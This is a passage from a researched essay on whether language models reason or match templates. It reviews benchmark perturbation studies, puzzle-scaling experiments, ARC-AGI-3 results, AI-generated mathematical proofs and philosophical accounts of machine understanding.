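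Adding conditions lowered the scores further. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In a harder version, the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. A final version also takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings the total to $18. Accuracy fell faster with each addition. A constant error rate per step would produce the opposite pattern, because each further step would lower accuracy slightly less than the one before. However, the added conditions may be harder than the original steps, since the model has to work out whether a discount applies before using it.

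The largest drops in accuracy came from adding details that don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On a set of such questions, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65%, and o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, also did significantly worse. Most models did not improve much when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail, although a few weaker ones improved considerably.

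This mistake looks like template matching. School problems usually mention a number because the solution needs it, and "five of them were" often comes before a subtraction. But a pupil who knows the conventions of school problems might make the same mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a child with real understanding wouldn't be confused by a change of names, but they didn't test any children. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

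### Longer puzzles

The best-known test of length is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which gave models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 disks need 255.

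They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which all write long chains of thought, and compared the last two with versions that don't. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were mostly well below their 64,000-token limit.

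*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the output limit might explain the failures. It estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens (its first version mistakenly said 5). At that rate, a full solution for up to 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens, so the limit could explain failures only on larger puzzles. If a model repeats the whole list of moves at every step, however, a puzzle with n disks takes about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens, and only puzzles with up to six disks fit. Claude began to fail at around eight disks, so the limit could explain those failures only if the models repeated themselves a great deal. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the models usually stopped well short of the limit.

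Ordinary slips don't fully explain the collapse either. Claude was almost perfect with five disks. If it solved 97% of those puzzles, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 78% with eight disks, but from eight disks up the solutions it considered in its reasoning were almost never right. It also made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before the 50th with 12. A model that applied one procedure with a fixed chance of error per move would not, on average, fail sooner on a taller stack. Claude may have done so partly because a taller stack is harder to keep track of.

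The models failed at about the same size even when given the algorithm, so they seem to have had more trouble carrying out the steps than finding them. This is a weakness, but a different one from not knowing the procedure. A short program could produce all 255 moves without a mistake.

Another puzzle, River Crossing, has a more serious flaw. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that under these rules, a boat that holds three people can't get more than five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for larger groups too, so the models' failures beyond five pairs are not evidence of poor reasoning.

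Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves, but it could write the 31 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the Tower of Hanoi is common on the web and larger versions of River Crossing are rare, though they had no access to the training data to check. If they are right, Claude's success depended more on familiarity than on the number of moves, as we would expect if it were matching a template.

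### Writing down the rule

Asking a model to state the procedure avoids the problem of slips. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) showed models 16 four-letter strings, each with a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string held one of two letters, which determined four cells of the grid. The models saw every possible string and had to write a Python program that produced the grids.

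A program that uses the rule needs 8 entries, each with a letter value and its four cells, for a total of 8 × 5 = 40 items. A program that lists all 16 cases in full needs 16 × 20 = 320 items. Scores range from 0 for the full list to 100 for the rule, with a penalty for wrong grids.

o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled a row, 57 when each controlled a square block, 27 for columns and 1 for cells scattered at random. Its programs for the scattered cells almost always produced the right grids, but they did so by listing nearly every case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 85 for rows to 4 for scattered cells, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93 to 10.

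Changing one letter at a time and seeing which cells change solves all four versions, so a model that used this procedure consistently would do equally well on each. Instead, these models found the rule when it matched a familiar layout and otherwise wrote the kind of table critics suspect they store. People would probably also find rows easier than scattered cells, but Xu and colleagues didn't test people. The newest models they tested are from early 2025.

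### Riddles without a trick

The most recent of these tests, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), includes both people and models from 2026. It uses 30 riddles from the internet, with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday follows Sunday.

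Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times and gave a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults each answered six. The researchers accepted any answer that made logical sense. They also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it, to see which riddles the models had memorized.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals continued almost word for word |
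|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74% | 51% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| People | 51% | 81% | not tested |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, while people did better on them. About 91% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is the clearest evidence here that a memorized template can keep a model from finding an easy answer.

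Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, getting 86% of the altered riddles right even though it had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6. Memorizing a riddle therefore doesn't always stop a model from solving an altered version. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but Greenblatt found that users couldn't switch it off in the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so 3.1 Pro may have reasoned before it answered. The experiment doesn't show how the other models would have done with extended reasoning.

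The altered riddles are also rather strange. One describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board, then asks how that is possible. A reader might reasonably suspect a trick or a typo. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be sensible, since most questions worded like riddles are riddles, but they argue that the models still failed to check whether this one needed a trick.

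### Mistakes that people make too

People also answer from memory without reading closely. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although the story is about Noah. The participants in the riddle experiment had less chance to make this kind of mistake. Very few reported knowing the riddles, and the researchers excluded the eight answers from those who did. The participants also had unlimited time, while the models had to give one answer and one sentence. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart and models that can reason before answering.

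Even so, people and the models made different kinds of mistakes. Taking the original riddles too literally accounted for 58% of people's mistakes on them. People looked for a trick in only 12% of the altered riddles, while the models looked for one in half. Most of the models, unlike most people, often failed to notice when a question was easy.

People also lose track during long calculations, and few could write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi from memory without a mistake. They may make the same mistake about the small kiwis, too. It is harder to imagine someone with the algorithm in front of them making 100 correct moves with 10 disks and then going wrong before the 50th move with 12. But only Fascendini and colleagues tested people and models on the same questions, so for the other tests the comparison with people is a guess.

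## Do results in mathematics and on novel puzzles go beyond recombination?

Language models have solved puzzles and mathematical problems that had no known solution when they were trained, so they can do more than retrieve stored answers. In the proofs that specialists have examined closely, the models mostly combined known techniques in new ways. It is harder to say whether they also invent concepts, partly because the line between inventing and recombining is also unclear in human work.

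### Chollet's test

The software engineer François Chollet has argued since 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost anything. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposed measuring "skill-acquisition efficiency" instead, roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A program that needs millions of games to learn to play chess well would score low, however well it ends up playing.

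In a 2023 essay, Chollet compared a language model to a database of small programs absorbed from text, and a prompt to a search query. Such a model can retrieve a program and blend it with its neighbours, but it has trouble when no stored program fits the task. In 2024 he added that solving a new task requires recombining known pieces into a new program on the spot, which he thought language models had long been unable to do. He therefore saw the right kind of recombination as a sign of intelligence, and objected that models reused old programs when a task required new ones.

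He designed the ARC puzzles, also published in 2019, to test for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the largest shape might always turn red. Solving them requires only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own rule, so learning more facts helps little.

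OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on these puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, though not on the ones in the test. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and now accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. His definition of intelligence hadn't changed, and he still didn't consider o3 generally intelligent because it failed some very easy puzzles.

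### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has since made them harder. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with the median for people who completed the same level.

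ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for Astra from September 2026, each using a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. With the other, the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to make room.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
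|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns describe the same model, and the Provider Adapter contains no solutions, so the gap suggests that Astra could work out the games but often lost track of its findings when it had to rely on its notes. The second column is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The first is better for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same harness.

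The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. That gap therefore doesn't measure progress over time. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol also did much better when it could keep its reasoning.

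At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This measure is close to Chollet's definition, since the number of actions shows how much experience of a game a player needed. But it excludes the computation between actions and any practice on similar games during training. If Astra had a lot of such practice, it learned quickly partly because of experience that the score doesn't include.

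In its working notes, Astra made up a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one coloured part. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a route-finding program to play a maze game, then added rules for combat and later a model of the moving guards. Route finding is a textbook technique, but this program was new and fitted a game that Astra had to work out for itself. Chollet had said that earlier models couldn't do this.

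ARC Prize considers the results meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's post before it was published, but his review is only indirect evidence of what he now thinks.

### Open problems and forgotten answers

Open mathematical problems can offer a stricter test of novelty, provided there is no published answer for a model to remember. Sometimes there is one that other mathematicians have lost track of. Many of the early successes were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand in papers and letters. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves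 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Amateurs made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price posted what they thought was a new solution to problem 333, then learned within hours that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Days later they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 problems and reported four new solutions, along with nine forgotten ones, which are useful to find but are evidence of good retrieval.

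Epoch AI, a research institute, built a more controlled test with Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős problems. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose 68 that he thought especially difficult and interesting. The models had at most 72 hours and $300 to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two problems and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

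Astra solved five problems when Epoch included less systematic attempts with bigger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four, but it failed every attempt at nearly all the other problems. The requirement to write in Lean lowers the scores. One 18-page AI proof took 1.2 million lines to formalize, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

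The 3% score soon seemed out of date as a measure of what AI could solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI. That count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it isn't comparable with Astra's score.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried some 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

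The checking is much less complete. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and the other two papers depended on that argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification.

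A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof contains no logical mistake, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the collection. They worry less about its most striking result, on the zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. That result's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

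The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean code, doesn't correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

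On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It published the proofs of two, but held back a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics while a committee of five physicists examines it, so outsiders can't yet assess that claim. They also know little about how the model found most of the October results, since OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten.

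### What went into one proof

The best-documented case is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of points gives n − 1 pairs. In 1946 Erdős found that a square grid does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified the model's proof and traced where its parts came from.

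The proof starts from Erdős's grid. If we write the point in column a and row b as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, the grid becomes a number system. Two points are √65 apart if their difference, a + bi, satisfies a² + b² = 65. Because 65 equals both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, there are 16 such differences, counting signs and order. A point well inside the grid therefore has 16 neighbours at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance one unit. Some totals other than 65 give more neighbours, but the number grows too slowly to refute the conjecture.

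The model moved to larger number systems, in which each number has f coordinates and each coordinate is a point in a plane. It took a large block of these numbers and kept one coordinate of each, which gives points on a flat surface again. Suppose that each added coordinate multiplies the number of points by at most A and the number of unit pairs by at least B. With f coordinates there are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, so

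pairs ≥ points^(log B / log A).

If B is larger than A, the power stays above 1 no matter how large f becomes. With A = 100 and B = 110, it would be about 1.02. In the simplified proof it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

It is difficult to keep B above A, because larger number systems usually bring larger penalties. The proof needed several tools:

| Ingredient | Where it came from | What it does |
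|---|---|---|
| The grid as a number system | Erdős's construction | Gives each point many neighbours at one distance |
| A counting argument | An idea of Michel, Soundararajan, Ellenberg and Venkatesh | Finds many numbers of size exactly 1 |
| Endless towers of number systems | Golod and Shafarevich | Keep the penalty per coordinate from growing |
| Letting f grow without limit | New for this problem | Turns a small gain per coordinate into a higher power |

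Even the last step had precedents. Mathematicians had used such towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, but those problems already involve many dimensions. It was less obvious that the towers would help with points on a flat surface. Alon and colleagues consider the main novelty to be two lemmas that connect the towers to unit distances. People then improved the argument. Will Sawin noticed that it could use a single prime number instead of many, and Alon and colleagues describe the model's version as needlessly subtle.

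### What mathematicians make of it

Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalization of Erdős's. He says that finding it would have required a good mathematician to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory well. Few people would have done all four. He credits the model with exceptional patience and wide technical knowledge, but notes that the proof offers no powerful new geometric tools.

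Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, tried to make the idea of difficulty more exact. Imagine giving an expert the shortest string of hints from which they could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because a solver without hints could try all 2^k strings. Gowers guesses that the hints for the unit distance proof would be short. They might begin with "look for a counterexample", which had never occurred to him, and go on to generalizing the grid. He suspects that a celebrated human proof of a related problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need a much longer string because it drew on several surprising ideas. He stresses that this is speculation. He also says he would have recommended the AI proof to a leading journal without hesitation.

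On this measure, a solver can make up for missing insight by searching more. A solver that can try a thousand times as many leads gains about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A model could therefore find a proof that every expert had missed without having ideas more original than theirs. Gowers doesn't claim this happened, and he saw no obvious sign in the model's written reasoning that it searches less efficiently than people do.

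Assessments of other proofs, where they exist, are similar. Henry Yuen proved part of a result about quantum games in 2016 and left the rest open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the AI proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew. He had not yet fully checked the proof. The paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve (a method of filtering whole numbers), but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together, according to Leech and colleagues.

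The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is a better candidate for a new approach. The problem is whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions using a suitable kind of formula. The model's proof does not need that definition, but it depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

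### Do people do more than recombine?

If human mathematicians mostly recombine known techniques, that these proofs do the same is a poor reason to dismiss them. Henri Poincaré argued in 1908 that mathematical creation consists of choosing the few useful combinations from the countless useless ones. By that standard, the model's choice of towers for the unit distance problem was creative. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

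The usual reply is that people also invent the concepts they combine. The unit distance proof, for example, relies on ideals, a new kind of object that Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind developed in the nineteenth century to restore unique factorization in number systems where it fails. In the number system that includes √−5, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The AI model took the concept of ideals from existing mathematics, along with number fields and the towers built from them.

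Dedekind arguably also worked with existing parts, since an ideal is itself a set of ordinary numbers. But he had to decide that this particular set was worth treating as if it were a number, which was not a known option in earlier mathematics. This is a real difference from choosing among known tools, though probably one of degree. It is also one of degree under Gowers's measure, because an unfamiliar concept would take a longer hint.

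No AI result has yet produced a concept that mathematicians have widely adopted, as they adopted Dedekind's ideals. Astra's shorthand for the ARC games was a new notation, but only one player used it, in one game. The new sieve might prove useful elsewhere. But most of these proofs are only weeks or months old, and mathematicians can take years to recognise a useful concept. Very few mathematicians ever introduce a concept as important as Dedekind's, so a model that never did could still be working as most mathematicians do.

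## Does combining facts and patterns amount to understanding?

A language model that joins two separately learned facts already understands something on some accounts of understanding, but not on others, however well it answers. The accounts differ over whether understanding depends on what a system can do, how it works inside, how its words connect to the world, or what it experiences. Researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of a model that completes "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964" and still disagree about whether it understands.

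### Four accounts of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), shortly before ChatGPT appeared. According to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Mitchell and Krakauer described understanding as causal knowledge about concepts and the relations between them, where a concept is a mental model of something in the world or of oneself. They did not propose a test for understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) reports that they concluded that the field needs to define "different modes of understanding", and that machines might have a different kind from people.

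*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) classifies existing accounts of understanding. Ability accounts identify understanding with performance, while internal-model accounts identify it with having the right representations or procedures inside the system. Either type can add a condition about the system's history or experience.

Imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the time in a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. Someone who equates understanding with test scores should prefer the table, while someone who cares about the internal workings should prefer the formula because it represents how distance depends on time. The formula also performs better on times that aren't in the table.

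Chen and colleagues also ask people to specify the system and what it is supposed to understand. A model that must answer immediately is a different system from the same model when it can write out its steps, which lets it do more, as pencil and paper do for a logic student. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, models could give the birthplace of Russ's spouse only when they wrote out the steps. If understanding is an ability, a model understands the invented family better when it can write out the steps.

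### If understanding is an ability

The philosopher James Woodward tied understanding to the ability to say what would happen if things were different. By this standard, a model that understands the Barack question should also answer it for other couples, and should give 1947 if asked to suppose that Barack had married Hillary Clinton. Models do this well when the prompt contains the facts, but much less reliably when they have to recall both facts themselves. When they recall the facts, success depends heavily on the kind of bridge entity, as Yang and colleagues found with countries and years. An account based on ability can treat this as partial understanding, since abilities come in degrees, but one right answer about a famous couple is then weak evidence of even partial understanding.

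In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues question whether tests designed for people can measure a model's abilities at all. A teacher can judge a student's grasp of a concept from a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

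To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of the Russian story, if

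f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*.

Such a model passes the exam that would prove understanding in a person, yet it has the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models can use the concepts they can define. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required a new example of it and 40% of those that required editing an example. They also gave the wrong answer to about 27.5% of yes-or-no questions about whether an example fits the concept. The published failure rate for these questions is 55% because the study doubles the share of mistakes, so that guessing would count as 100%.

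In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't fit the scheme. The researchers measured this kind of inconsistency by asking models whether their own examples were valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases (again, half the published score), while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in 1.5%.

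An automated version of the test had models write new questions related to one they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. o3-mini did no better than average, and about a third of its grades were wrong by its own standards. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

Correctly defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues added a requirement to answer classification questions correctly and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered ten further questions correctly, and a model that gets 90% of such questions right will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

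People might also fail the same tasks. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes that an informed person wouldn't make, but scores from people would be more convincing. Their definition has a related weakness, because a single wrong label makes f differ from f\*. An economics student who can define a dominant strategy may still slip when constructing a game that has one, and nobody would call the student's grasp of the concept a facade. The cases where a model rejects its own work are better evidence than the overall rates. All the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier.

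Mancoridis and colleagues don't count a single fact, such as the year of Lincoln's birth, as a concept. The closest parallel in two-hop questions is the compositionality gap. If a person knew both facts but couldn't join them, we would doubt that they understood the question.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against identifying intelligence with any kind of performance. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to every conversation possible within a fixed time. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Philosophers call this machine Blockhead, and on one sceptical view, language models are a practical approximation of it.

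No real model could store every sensible text, because there are far too many, just as there are too many combinations of facts or skills. Even if only ten next tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible texts of twenty tokens.

This rules out a complete table, but it doesn't show that the model understands. A model could answer from millions of small tables and rough rules, each covering many cases, much as Llama 3 8B does subtraction. The size of the table also doesn't undermine Block's argument, which is about what behaviour can prove. If a machine could in principle converse perfectly without understanding, then understanding isn't the same as conversing perfectly, even if nobody can build the machine.

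Removing parts of a model can help separate stored answers from procedures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes work by Merullo and colleagues, who distinguished weights that matter across many inputs from specialised weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the specialised weights, the model largely lost its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. Answering the Barack question from memory would need both kinds of weights, because the model must both recall the facts and connect them.

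### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the mind's internal structure must explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In the classical theory of mind, thoughts have parts that recombine, so a mind that can build one of these thoughts has everything it needs to build the other.

Neural networks don't guarantee systematicity. An engineer could train one to represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network does turn out to be systematic, there are two possible explanations. Either the systematicity is an accident of training, in which case the neural network theory doesn't explain it, or the network has built a classical system of parts and rules, in which case the classical theory was right and the network is merely the hardware.

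The reversal curse is a failure of recall, though it resembles a violation of systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn require that someone who can think one thought can also think a related one, and GPT-4 can process a sentence with Tom Cruise and his mother in either order. But it fails to recall the fact that links them when it starts from one of the two names. Small transformers come closer to violating systematicity when they fail to combine facts that appeared only separately in training, because they can apply a rule to one couple but not to another whose facts they also know.

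Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) by training networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included many combinations of other verbs but presented "jump" only on its own. When tested on "jump twice" and similar commands, the best network got about 1% right. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) cites this among other results in which networks did much worse when familiar words appeared in new contexts.

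In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a different training method could remove the failure. They also tested 25 people on a comparable task. Participants saw 14 examples of nonsense instructions paired with rows of coloured circles. For example, "dax" meant one red circle and "dax fep" meant three, so participants had to work out that "fep" meant "three times" and apply it to other words. They produced the right row about 81% of the time. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving every word one colour.

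Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of such miniature languages, each with new meanings for the words, so that it had to learn how to combine new words from a few examples. It scored about 82% and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. But it failed completely when the 2018 task required longer sequences of actions than those in its training, and Goodale and Mascarenhas later found that it struggled with slightly unfamiliar rules.

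The human score matters because critics often compare networks with a perfect rule-follower. Defenders of the classical theory can reply that people have the rule but sometimes misapply it, as they do in arithmetic. If so, a network's mistakes alone can't show that it lacks the rule. Lake and Baroni's success doesn't answer the explanatory part of the argument, because they trained the network specifically to behave systematically.

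These were small networks trained from scratch. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, point out that such tests don't work well for pretrained models, because ordinary training text probably already contains much of the simple English in the tests. They tested older open models on how adjectives and nouns combine. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal, and a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

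Larger models sometimes did worse. On the turncoat test, accuracy fell from 67% in the smaller version of Llama 2 to 46% in the larger one, and from 77% to 45% for Gemma 2. Yet the researchers could distinguish the cases better than chance throughout by measuring the models' internal states. These models would do better on an account of understanding based on internal models than on one based on ability. However, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge, their measurements show only that information is present, and a model might not use it when it answers.

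### What Beckmann and Queloz look for inside

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections, and look for structures inside language models that could make those connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own requirement.

Conceptual understanding requires a feature that unites the different ways something can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which becomes active for photographs of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. The feature also has to be specific to this bridge rather than to famous landmarks in general, and the model has to use it. When Anthropic's researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its own physical form was, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

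State-of-the-world understanding needs connections between features that reflect how things happen to be. Some of these connections are fixed after training, such as the link from a feature for Marie Curie to one for physicists. Others have to change with events. Beckmann and Queloz's example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which each move can flip many of the opponent's discs. The model was never given the rules or a picture of the board, but it made legal moves in games that began with an opening excluded from its training. Those games make up about a quarter of all possible ones.

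Researchers found that the model's internal states represent the whole board. They could read each of the 64 squares with a simple linear formula once they asked whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. When they changed the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The record seems to lose influence near the end of a game, where simpler rules may be enough.

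Principled understanding needs a compact circuit that generates the right answers for a whole class of inputs, so that the model no longer depends on memorized cases. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 55 + 71, the sum is 126, so the answer is 13. The model grokked this task, and its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through its training examples.

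It had learned to treat the numbers as positions on a circle, where going past 112 leads back to 0. It adds a and b by combining two rotations, then gives each possible answer c a score that behaves roughly like

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

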